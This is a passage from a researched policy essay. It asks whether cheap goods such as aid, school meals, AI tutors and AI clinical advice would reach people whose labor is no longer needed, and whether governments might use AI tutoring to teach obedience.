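Putting the salts in people's homes increases their use but doesn't make it universal. In a trial in Uganda that Wagner and other colleagues published in 2019, health workers delivered free packets to families before any child fell ill. Families used the salts in 77% of cases, compared with 56% in villages without deliveries. Nearly a quarter of sick children in the villages with deliveries still went without the salts, even though the packets were free and probably already in the house.

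### The American aid cuts of 2025

The US government spent roughly $12 billion on health in poorer countries in 2024, less than 0.2% of the federal budget, or about $35 per American. In March 2025, Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, estimated that American aid of all kinds was saving about 3.3 million lives a year (with a range from 2.3 to 5.6 million), roughly 2.7 million of them through health programs. The health spending therefore comes to about $4,400 per life saved, far less than rich countries pay to save a life at home.

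In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid. By March it had canceled more than 80% of the programs run by USAID, the agency that managed most of it, and in July it closed the agency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had issued an early waiver for lifesaving work, including HIV treatment, but many clinics stayed shut because the officials who would have approved their payments had lost their jobs or their access to the payment system.

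Estimates of the deaths vary widely. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Cavalcanti and colleagues projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the USAID cuts continued (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million). They compared death rates in countries and years with more or less USAID money, adjusting for factors such as income and education. Countries that received more aid may have differed in other ways they didn't adjust for. They also assumed that the cuts would stay as deep as they were in early 2025 and that nobody would fill the gap, but Congress later approved over $9 billion for global health in 2026. I would treat 14 million as too high given what has happened since.

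An estimate by Brooke Nichols, an epidemiologist at Boston University, had reached about 600,000 deaths by November 2025, two thirds of them children. Nichols multiplies the number of people who lost each service by the usual risk of dying without it, rather than counting recorded deaths. Rubio told Congress that nobody had died because of the cuts. Given how many people depended on the canceled programs, his claim is much harder to believe than a death toll in the hundreds of thousands.

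Few Americans seem to have wanted this outcome, and few knew how little the aid cost. In a poll that the health research group KFF published in early 2025, people guessed on average that foreign aid took 26% of the federal budget, when it actually takes about 1%. The share who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% when the pollsters told them the true figure. The premise that weak motives are enough when a good is cheap therefore depends on people knowing that it is cheap.

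USAID had bought about 500 tons of high-energy biscuits for roughly $800,000, enough to feed 1.5 million children for a week. *The Atlantic* reported in July 2025 that staff repeatedly asked their new superiors for permission to distribute them but never received it. When the biscuits were about to expire, the government paid another $130,000 to burn them. The food was already paid for, so using it might well have cost less than destroying it. The people with authority were busy dismantling the agency and didn't make the biscuits a priority, though no one seems to have wanted the children to go hungry.

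### Food money that governors turned down

Since 2024 the US federal government has offered $120 each summer for every child who gets free or cheap school lunches. The federal government pays for all of the food, and states that take part pay half the cost of running the program. In an earlier federal trial, a somewhat larger benefit reduced the most severe kind of food insecurity among children by a third. Thirteen states did not take part in the first summer.

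Iowa would have paid $2.2 million to bring in about $29 million for 240,000 children. That is about $9 from the state for every $120, and the state had a budget surplus of more than $1 billion at the time. Governor Kim Reynolds said the program was unsustainable and that a payment card does nothing for nutrition during an epidemic of childhood obesity. Iowa later offered boxes of food it had chosen, which suggests that she objected less to feeding the children than to letting their parents choose the food.

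Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, at first declined $18 million, saying he didn't believe in welfare. He changed his mind within two months, after meeting young people who told him about going hungry. Texas first said it couldn't build the system in time. In 2025 its legislature set aside $60 million to run the program, which would have brought in about $450 million a year. Governor Greg Abbott vetoed the money, citing uncertainty about other federal costs.

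These children were citizens, and their parents could vote. Pillen's remark is also a fair example of the drift described earlier. He based his decision about a program that cost Nebraska about $2 per child on his opinion of welfare in general, which costs states a lot.

### Where cheapness did work

In 1974, when WHO began its routine childhood vaccination program, fewer than 5% of the world's infants got the basic vaccines. By 1980, about 20% had received three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and by 1990 about 75% had. Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives over the program's first fifty years. Most of the recipients were poor children who could do nothing for the countries that donated the money.

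Those donors often had weak motives, but other people involved had strong ones. James Grant, who ran UNICEF in the 1980s, spent years pressing presidents and generals to vaccinate their countries' children, and his campaign led to the 1985 ceasefires in El Salvador. Thousands of officials worked only on vaccination. Many governments also expected the children to grow up and work. The record therefore supports the claim that weak motives are enough to fund a cheap good, provided that someone with a strong motive organizes the effort.

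Smallpox eradication is less useful evidence than people often suppose that weak concern for others is enough when a good is cheap. The final campaign, from 1967 to 1980, cost about $300 million and ended a disease that had been killing some two million people a year. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it despite the Cold War. But the United States had been spending around $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, so eradication would have been a good investment even for a country that cared only about itself.

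Iodized salt comes closest to being provided by default. A lack of iodine in pregnancy can damage a child's brain, and adding iodine to salt prevents this for a few cents. Once a government requires it and the large producers comply, nobody has to persuade mothers, train nurses or find remote villages, because people get the iodine in salt they already buy, and most have probably never thought about it. Coverage rose from under a fifth of households around 1990 to nearly nine in ten people today.

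### Neglect, delivery and objection

The failures have different causes, and AI would remove some more easily than others.

*Neglect* caused the failure with the biscuits and much of the shortfall in rehydration salts. Nobody with authority attends to the help, even though nobody opposes it. AI could help most here. A minister could tell an AI system to make sure every sick child gets the salts, and it would keep checking long after the minister had forgotten. Ruth could also get around the neglect herself. In the Indian experiment, parents who knew what to ask for got it far more often, and a half-cent consultation is a good way to tell them. But a careless order can also do more damage when AI carries it out. In 2025, a small staff took a few weeks to cancel thousands of aid programs, which an AI system could do in an afternoon.

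Other people miss out because delivery costs more than the good. According to the State Department's September 2025 health strategy, about a quarter of American health aid bought drugs and other supplies. About 15% paid for health workers in the field, and the rest went on management, technical advice and overhead. AI could do much of the work in that last category. But it can't drive a refrigerated truck through a war zone, and about half of the world's unvaccinated infants live in 26 countries with conflicts or very weak governments. Daniel's inhaler, unlike his AI tutoring, also has to be physically delivered.

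AI alone doesn't remove *objection*, where someone with power doesn't want the help to go out. Reynolds and Abbott had enough money and staff, and the program already cost them so little that making it cheaper would probably not have changed their minds. A ruler who fears an educated public has a stronger reason to object than either of them had.

### How far this carries over to a much richer world

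Greater wealth would shrink the share of their budgets that payers spend on these goods, but in most of these cases that share was already tiny. If the American economy had been a hundred times larger in 2025, health aid would have fallen from less than 0.2% of the budget to less than 0.002%, and the administration would have disliked USAID just as much. I don't think extra wealth would have saved many of the canceled programs. It might have helped with more expensive needs, such as the trucks and nurses required to reach the last infants.

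The aid cuts may overstate the danger for Ruth, since governments usually treat their own citizens better than foreigners. They may also understate it. Foreigners can't vote American officials out of office, and if AI weakens elections as Kulveit and colleagues fear, Ruth couldn't either. The summer food money is a closer comparison in one respect, because it was for a government's own people, and about a quarter of the states refused it even though those people could vote. One of the governors who refused it, Pillen, gave way quickly after he met some of the children. But he had to run for reelection, and a ruler who never faces voters might never meet the children affected.

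The vaccination record is encouraging about coverage but less encouraging about whether weak motives are enough, because it depended on people like Grant. I think the most important unknown is whether AI agents could take their place. An agent could do the tireless organizing, but Grant also argued with presidents who had other plans, and an obedient AI would presumably stop when the president told it to.

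Objectors can also block some goods more easily than others. The governors could stop the food money because it had to pass through their agencies. They would have found it harder to stop people from using an open-weight tutor on a neighbor's computer.

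## Whether people would get good teaching and care or a poor substitute

A child can have unrestricted access to an AI tutor and still not learn to read. A provider that only wants to look generous may do no more than give every child a login, even if few of them use it.

Citizens whose labor is no longer needed would find it hard to demand better service. They wouldn't be paying, so they couldn't withhold payment, and they may have no other provider to turn to. The provider may save a little money whenever one of them stops using the service. They could complain or vote, but first they would have to know that the service was bad, and teaching and medicine are hard to judge. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because customers often can't tell how good they are even after using them. A parent, for example, can't see how well her child would be reading with a different tutor.

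Popularity is a poor guide to quality too. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version that only guided students avoided this harm. A provider that went by what users liked might well choose the version that gives them answers.

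### A tutor that students rarely asked

Oreopoulos and Low's experiment is, as far as they know, the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. It ran for two school years, ending in spring 2026, at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a nonprofit's online learning platform, which chose exercises based on each student's latest test scores. From any exercise, students could click once to open Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds the answer. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

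Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the others. The first year's effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but in the second year the difference was about 0.08, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 53rd percentile. Good human tutoring raises scores by around 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the Khan Academy license cost about $15.

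That is a good return on $15, but the AI may have contributed very little of it. An earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice over a year, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee gain fell between the two, at 0.0072 per hour. No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so we can't tell how much the AI added.

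Judging by what students typed, the AI is unlikely to have made a large contribution. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year with their exercises. Nearly all of them (96%) used Khanmigo at some point. But the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days, and when an exercise session included a mistake, that student wrote to it just 17% of the time. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

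In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically soon after the page loaded, but there was no detectable increase in how much students used it.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute this mainly to the students' reluctance. Asking for help takes effort now, while the benefit of understanding one mistake in one problem is distant and uncertain. But this explanation may understate the software's shortcomings. A good human tutor doesn't wait for a struggling twelve-year-old to ask for help, and Khanmigo could only exchange typed messages.

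Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, accepts much of this. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he denies that AI tutoring has failed but concedes that the first Khanmigo changed learning less than many had hoped. He says it worked as intended for students who engaged with it, but that it relied on them to notice when they needed help and know how to ask. The redesigned version prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. All of Khan Academy's partner districts are due to use it this school year. The Tennessee trial ended before the redesign reached schools.

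Khan and the researchers disagree more about the size of the effect. Many students did well enough to leave the remedial sessions, but the researchers kept them in the results. Adjusting for this, they estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part throughout the second year. Khan treats 0.14 as the real result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* and describes it as the gain of students who stayed all year, but the researchers did not compare those students separately. They divided the second year's overall effect by the share of terms that students had spent in the program, about 61%. The resulting estimate is too high if students kept benefiting after they left. Khan's stronger point is that most of the control group was using rival software, so the trial was not comparing Khan Academy with nothing.

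Children closer to Daniel's age made even less use of an AI reading tutor in two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). One took place in an after-school program for grades 1 to 5 and the other during the school day for grades 1 to 3. Every child was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Of the children who were supposed to work alone, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the tutor. Average use was two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, compared with the 30 minutes its maker recommends. The children who used it tended to be better students already.

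Other children in the same trials had a human helper who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but didn't teach reading. In the second district, the helpers were middle school students. The helpers raised use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not improve. Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because the children used it far less than they would need to.

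Adults may be partly responsible for the low use. In the weeks when children working alone used the tutor, they averaged 13 and 26 minutes, which is reasonable for a small child. But they used it in only four or five weeks of programs that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks, so adults may not have held the session in many of the other weeks.

### Trials in which students learned more

Two other trials had better results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. For four weeks, pupils in Years 9 and 10 revised a science topic their teachers had already covered. Each pupil was randomly assigned to either one 30-minute Medly activity a week or 30 minutes of revision with anything else. The Medly group then averaged 13.95 out of 35 on a test, and the other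 group averaged 11.39. The effect size was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48), which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

However, 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test never took the second. More of the control group dropped out (33%, against 28%), so the two groups may not have been alike by the end. The test also closely matched what pupils had been revising, and nobody checked whether they remembered it months later. Harrison and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

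The second trial, reported in Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, covered 7,200 students. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought their own classes needed, and randomly chose which classes would get them at once and which a term later. Some instructors made coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers. Others had students interview simulated managers or customers. The researchers then compared each class's results on exams taken without AI with those from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI, or by 0.26 if every class counts equally. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.51.

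Required use could explain part of the contrast with Tennessee. Medly set the questions and marked the answers, so pupils couldn't do the assigned activity without it. The Tennessee students had to practice, but they could choose whether to talk to the AI.

This explanation fits the universities less well. About half of the 25 instructors reported uneven use, and one said that some students used the AI a lot "while the rest used it once". Course records showed no increase in engagement. But most instructors made students attempt a problem before the AI would give them an answer, so students who did use it had to think.

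Oreopoulos and other colleagues tested mandatory use more directly in a small experiment in the same Tennessee district. According to Chalkbeat, an AI chatbot appeared without students asking for it, and they could move on only after answering correctly. These students worked more slowly and made fewer mistakes. A week later, without the AI, they did slightly better than a control group, but the estimate was imprecise.

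The trials also differ in ways unrelated to required use. Medly's test covered one topic, and gains are usually larger on a narrow test than on a broad one like Tennessee's. University students have already shown that they can study, while the Tennessee students were in remedial classes because they had fallen behind. Required use probably helps, but these trials don't show that it is the main reason for the difference.

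The better results depended on a lot of human effort, which is worrying if the provider is only weakly motivated. A provider can copy software for almost nothing, but it would still need instructors who know where students get stuck and keep rewriting the AI's instructions until they work. More capable AI might eventually do that job too, by adapting lessons to each class and noticing who has stopped trying. Somebody would still have to want it to do this, and give it enough authority to keep a bored child from quitting the lesson.

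### Learning when no job rewards it

GCSE pupils and university students expect their grades to matter. Idle citizens may not, since better grades would never get them a better job. A simple model helps to show how much this would change. A student makes the effort to learn if

p + βF > e,

where e is the effort that a lesson takes, p is whatever makes it rewarding at the time (interest, praise, staying out of trouble), F is the benefit in later life, and β, between 0 and 1, is how much the student cares about the future. Suppose a lesson takes $3 worth of effort and would add $10 to a teenager's later wages. If β is 0.2, those wages count for only $2 today. With another $1.50 of immediate reward, the total is $3.50 and the student works. If the wages disappear, $1.50 is left and the student does something else.

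An adult who sits beside the student and takes an interest could make up the difference by raising p to $3.50. For a child of Daniel's age, β is close to zero, and future wages probably never motivated him much. Children that young mostly work because a parent or teacher expects it. They would suffer indirectly if adults who had pushed them for the sake of a career stopped pushing.

Mass idleness would also give parents more time. "It may be that human attention is the key ingredient", Oreopoulos and Low write, and a country with many people like Ruth would have plenty of it. In Robinson and colleagues' second district, helpers in their early teens nearly doubled the time small children spent with the tutor, from about five minutes a week to almost ten. That was still far too little to improve the children's reading, but a parent at home every day could do much more.

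Deadlines would be harder to replace. One of the university instructors saw students turn to the AI more as an assignment's deadline approached. If employers stop asking for certificates, a government might reasonably stop holding the exams, and students would lose one of their main reasons to study now rather than later.

People might still learn for enjoyment. Millions study chess for that reason, even though computers have beaten the best players since 1997. But few fourteen-year-olds enjoy algebra. If learning became a hobby, children whose parents read to them would probably do most of it. Oreopoulos and Low cite research finding that advantaged families already use more of the optional help that schools offer.

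Some of the loss might not matter, since a person with no use for algebra can live well without it. But citizens without work would still need to read and write well enough to understand a diagnosis, find out what care patients in other countries get, and write a complaint that somebody might take seriously.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial that Gupta cites tested whether better medical advice makes people healthier. It ran in 16 primary care clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results for 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without an AI adviser called AI Consult. AI Consult read what the officer typed into the patient's record, suggested diagnoses and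 treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore its advice.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Applied to a failure rate of 2.0%, the interval includes anything from nine fewer failures per thousand patients to one or two more.

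The advice did improve the officers' work. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that experienced clinicians who didn't know which records came from the AI group judged that group's notes and treatment plans to be better. Officers with AI also chose cheaper antibiotics. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, plausibly suggests that patients did no better because many people who visit a primary care clinic have something that will clear up anyway, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes.

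The trial is weak evidence about what Ruth would get. It tested a model from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It also gave AI to patients who already had a trained person in front of them. Somebody with no clinician could gain far more from the same advice, because it would replace guesswork, but could also come to more harm, because nobody would be there to catch a mistake. Fourteen days is also too short to tell whether a child's asthma is under control.

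Adding a person doesn't reliably improve on AI alone. Gupta's Hindustan Times article mentions an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

Patients would also struggle to notice bad care because the failure rate is so low. If careless advice doubled treatment failures from 2% to 4%, it would cause one extra failure in every fifty visits. A person who saw a clinician twice a year would experience one of these extra failures about every 25 years, and would probably blame bad luck.

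### First class and economy class

Critics expect medicine to split into two classes, with the poor treated by AI while the rich still see human clinicians. Tim Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, discusses whether AI would create an "economy class" of care, but suggests that it may matter more whether AI brings good medical expertise to more people or to fewer.

Karim Sariahmed and Marc Shi, two American doctors with many poor patients, worry in *The Last Thing US Healthcare Needs Is an AI Takeover* (2026) that AI tools will get worse once enough clinics depend on them. A small company that listens to doctors and patients today may sell itself to a large one that cuts corners, and by then the clinics will find it hard to stop using its tools. They also think enthusiasm for AI draws attention away from what is making their patients ill, including evictions and the loss of Medicaid, which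 even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't do much to fix.

The two classes might also differ in how good their AI is. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) warns that insurers are using AI to deny claims while poorly funded clinics struggle to afford comparable systems. A patient's clinic could then be using a weak AI to request treatment while the insurer uses a stronger one to deny payment.

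Sariahmed and Shi were answering Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Walker and Gorenstein (2026) report in *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'* that Wachter is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine. In her book *Dr Bot*, extracted in Pakenham-Walsh (2025), Charlotte Blease objects to comparing AI with the very best doctors, because for most of the world the alternative is no medical attention at all. She too fears that companies will charge for the best diagnostic tools. Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates a health information network, replies that even if they do, anyone with internet access will have very good tools.

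Khan similarly argues that banning AI from classrooms would mainly hurt children who have nothing else, because rich families will always find excellent tutors.

People who call AI care an improvement and people who call it a poor substitute can both be right, because they are comparing it with different things. Suppose a child with untreated asthma wakes on 200 nights a year. An AI doctor and an inhaler reduce that to 80, and adding a nurse who watches the child use the inhaler and corrects a common mistake reduces it to 30. In a village that never had a clinic, the AI doctor spares the child 120 bad nights a year. If a town had a nurse and the government dismissed her when the same AI doctor arrived, the child has 50 more bad nights a year than before.

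Idle citizens in rich countries would mostly be in Daniel's position. "Better than nothing" is a good reason to send AI to the village, but it is a low standard for people who used to have a school and a clinic, and it would suit a government that wanted to save money.

For some things, human care may not be better than AI care, though the critics assume it is. The physician John Lantos, writing about his own treatment, says his doctors were excellent at high-tech procedures but chatbots were better at understanding what was going on. He expects AI to do the thinking and counseling while doctors insert stents. Lantos had skilled doctors as well as chatbots, so his experience supports combining the two more than it supports AI on its own. But his experience fits the diagnostic results of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, and it suggests that rich people will want AI too.

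If so, the main advantage the rich have over Ruth might be people who act on the advice. StudentBench found that some cheap models taught about as well as the most expensive ones, so the difference between them could be fairly small, at least in teaching. It is harder to cheaply provide a person who makes a child sit down and try, or who gets an inhaler from a reluctant pharmacy.

Even where a clinic keeps its staff, they may not add much. China Youth Daily (2026) reports a talk by Zeng Dian, a former doctor at Tsinghua University who helped survey doctors in rich, middle-income and poor areas around the world. She found that AI narrowed the gap between these doctors. But those in poor areas mostly accepted its answers passively, and she couldn't tell whether they understood the reasoning or whether the advice suited their patients. Zeng compares a doctor using AI to a pilot using an autopilot,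 who has to keep practicing to be able to take over in an emergency. A doctor who has lost the skill to take over would reassure Ruth but wouldn't make Daniel any safer.

### How anyone would notice a decline

A government could report that 96% of students had used their AI tutor, as was true in Hamilton County. Measuring results independently would show whether the students had learned anything. For Daniel, useful measures would be his score on a reading test that the tutor's maker didn't write, and the number of nights he wakes or goes to an emergency department. Someone other than the provider would also have to choose which numbers to publish, because even honest people prefer the flattering ones, as Khan did with 0.14.

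Measuring results is harder in medicine than in schools. To have a good chance of detecting a change d in a failure rate p, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each of two groups. To notice failures rising from 2.0% to 2.2%, they would need about 78,000 in each. University of Birmingham likewise suggests that trials may need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects. A single clinic or a local newspaper could never collect that many cases. The provider would have them in its own records, so outsiders could check its claims only if it let them see the data.

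Governments would also have to keep evaluating AI services, because the services change quickly. A provider could pass an evaluation with a strong model and switch to a cheaper one the following month. Harrison and colleagues point out that schools may be using a different version by the time a long trial ends, and recommend short randomized trials that schools repeat with each new version. These would be cheap to run, but each one needs a comparison group, and a government that had replaced every human teacher would have no human teaching to compare with the AI.

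A second sign of decline would be a longer wait to reach a person. Rising Kashmir's *Care With a Human Touch* argues that patients should know how to reach a qualified professional and have a clear way to complain. Both are easy to promise, so it would be better to measure how many days people wait and how often the person they reach changes the AI's decision. If staff never overrule it, either the AI is nearly perfect or they are approving whatever it recommends. An outside doctor could tell which by reviewing a few hundred cases.

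The third sign is whether powerful people use the same service. A minister whose daughter has the same tutor as Daniel will hear about its faults and want them fixed, even if she doesn't care about Daniel. This sign is easy to fake, because the same app can run a better model for some accounts, and the minister may also pay someone to sit with her daughter. Inspectors would need to compare the model, the usage limits and the human help each child gets. If ministers could see any doctor they liked and still took their own children to the free AI, with nothing added, Ruth would have much less reason to worry about the quality of the service she was getting.

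## Teaching and health monitoring as means of control

An AI tutor could be as good as the one a minister's daughter uses and still teach Daniel to obey the minister. A government that wants his obedience has a reason to pay for the tutor even if it does not care about him or expect him ever to work. The desire for control makes free teaching and medicine more likely, but it also changes what Daniel learns and what his family gives up in return.

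### Schools that states built to teach obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that European and Latin American states created mass primary schooling mainly to make future citizens accept their authority. She bases part of her case on timing. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, when it was still agrarian, while England, which industrialized first, fell behind the rest of Europe in schooling. States often created mass schooling shortly after mass violence against them, and usually decades before they became democracies.

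Paglayan tested this by comparing enrollment in countries with and without civil wars, using data for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015. Enrollment followed similar trends in both groups before the wars, then rose faster in the countries that had one. In nondemocratic countries, about 20% of children were in primary school just before the war, and twenty years later the war had added roughly 11 percentage points. Paglayan concedes that other upheavals in the same years could explain some of the increase.

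Her most detailed case is Chile, where rebels from the mining province of Atacama nearly defeated the central government in 1859. Bills to organize primary schooling had failed in Congress in 1843 and 1849, but one passed in 1860, with a national curriculum and a corps of inspectors. The government then opened schools fastest in Atacama. It expanded schooling only slightly more in rebel provinces it had subdued easily than in loyal ones. The rebels wanted the Church out of public affairs, but the new curriculum included Christian doctrine, so the schools weren't a concession to them. Children read in one textbook that a subject must obey and behave well.

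Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, trace much of the growth in schooling to foreign wars and rivalries. In an interview with the social scientist Alice Evans, Paglayan says she reanalyzed data on foreign wars and found that enrollment in Western countries fell during the wars and only recovered afterwards. The link held up outside the West.

If Paglayan is right, the state's interest in schooling doesn't depend on anybody's labor. Frederick II of Prussia worried that village children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks. A government whose citizens no longer work could keep its schools for the same reason Prussia founded them, and this is probably the best historical reason to expect that Daniel would get some kind of teaching.

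But these governments turned to schools after force had failed. When food riots spread through France in the early 1830s, members of the National Guard joined the rioters they had orders to suppress. François Guizot, a minister at the time, recalled the attempt to suppress the riots as futile, and he later drafted the school law of 1833. Armed drones wouldn't join a riot, and a government that can rely on force has less need to teach obedience, just as Chile's had less need of schools where it had won easily. On the other hand, Guizot's schools needed buildings and teachers, while an AI tutor costs $64 a year, so a much weaker fear of unrest would now justify the expense. We can't tell from the nineteenth century which of these changes matters more.

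Reviewers mostly accept Paglayan's evidence but question how much it explains. Zimmerman (2025), in *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, calls the book terrific but finds it unclear who the "elites" are and how anyone can know their motives. He adds that many poor and Black Americans were eager for schools because they expected education to improve their lives. The United States also fits the theory badly, because almost all white men could vote before mass schooling began there and the country never adopted a national curriculum.

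In *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, Matus (2025) objects that the book leaves out teachers and pupils, who often had aims of their own. Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary helped revive a national culture, and Romanian teachers resisted their own education minister's reforms. Zimmerman similarly doubts that children listen to much of the moral advice they get at school.

These are good reasons to doubt that the lessons worked, but Paglayan's claim is about why governments paid for them. She tells Evans that Argentina's schools probably backfired. The liberals in power there added science and algebra because they believed that people who could think abstractly would see for themselves that rebellion was wrong. The schools helped produce an educated middle class, which formed its own party and eventually overthrew the regime. England's rulers had feared a similar outcome,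 and for decades they saw mass schooling as a danger because they thought people who could read would read radical pamphlets.

### What rulers supply and what they hold back

Fears and hopes about schooling can both be correct because kinds of education differ in their effects. In *Development and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) separate *coordination goods*, which help a government's opponents find one another and act together, from other public goods. The four they list are political rights such as free speech, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and broad access to higher education. Opponents need these to spread information, recruit members and choose leaders. Primary schooling, health care and public transport help them much less.

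The two political scientists compared about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 and found that autocrats withheld coordination goods far more consistently than other public goods. A free press and civil liberties lowered an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, while other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. By this account, Fidel Castro risked nothing when he improved Cuba's health care, and Kim Jong Il risked little when his government committed itself to a literacy rate above 95 percent.

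Cost doesn't explain the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs point out that coordination goods generally cost no more than other public goods, and that governments sometimes pay extra to suppress them, for example by jamming broadcasts. Making coordination goods cheaper would therefore change little.

Together with Paglayan's history, this predicts that a government with a strong control motive and little kindness will offer basic schooling and health care, use the schooling to teach obedience, and withhold whatever helps people organize, even if it costs nothing. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that every service is free to provide. The middle columns show each service's yearly value to the government, counting all its motives, and how much the government fears the service.

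| Service for one citizen | Value to the government | Risk to the government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading lessons with stories about loyal citizens | $12 | $2 | Offered |
| The same lessons with ordinary stories | $4 | $2 | Passed over for the version above |
| Advice about asthma | $5 | $0 | Offered |
| Help with starting a tenants' association | $1 | $6 | Withheld |
| A university course in law | $3 | $8 | Withheld |

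Human schools can't easily teach what a government wants children to know without also making political opposition easier. A child who learns to read can also read a political pamphlet, and three hundred parents who meet at the school gate every afternoon can easily start talking about the government. An AI tutor teaches each child alone at home, so it could teach everything the government wants children to know without their parents ever meeting.

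Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that autocrats had to limit how much they hindered political organization, because going too far could also hinder business and slow the economy. In the richest countries, suppression and growth didn't combine well. Mass idleness would also remove some of this restraint, because if AI does the work, a government can stop people from communicating freely and lose very little output.

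Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model the same problem with money that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. With slightly different letters, the government's income is

F + t·N·f(g),

where F is the income that needs no work, N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government supplies an amount g of public goods. A government that lives on taxes earns back part of what it spends on g, but public goods, especially free assembly and a free press, also make a revolt more likely to succeed. When nobody works, the second term is zero, and from the ruler's side g brings expense and danger without any revenue.

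Their data fit this. Under the threat of revolution, governments with a lot of unearned income cut public goods and tended to become more authoritarian, while governments without it supplied more and became more democratic. But the model treats public goods as a single quantity, and a government that fears revolution has no need to cut basic schooling if it can restrict free assembly separately.

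### Slanted lessons

China already regulates in some detail what chatbots may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test for compliance. The company assembles banks of test questions, and its model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot that changes the subject whenever politics comes up would fail. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers also have to be acceptable. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

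Earlier states needed many teachers to deliver the approved answer. Prussia and its imitators chose them more for their moral character than for their learning, as Paglayan tells Evans, and Latin American governments recruited women partly because they thought women were docile. Inspectors had to travel from school to school to check what was taught, and a bored or skeptical teacher could still rush through the patriotic chapter or show doubt while reading it aloud. With an AI tutor, a government can change what every child is taught in one evening by editing the tutor's instructions, and it can read every lesson afterwards.

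Experiments suggest that such lessons could change opinions. Kobi Hackenburg, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues published three large ones in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and AI models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. In the most persuasive setup, one short conversation moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. In a follow-up on some of the conversations, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

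Tailoring the argument to the person made it only a little more persuasive, which is mildly reassuring about a tutor that knows Daniel well. The AI persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made it more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A government that trained its tutor to persuade might therefore make it worse at teaching everything else.

An AI tutor that helps with homework could change students' opinions without arguing openly. In experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in 2026, people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. When the suggestions favored one side, the writers' opinions moved toward it, and most of them didn't notice. Warning them about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

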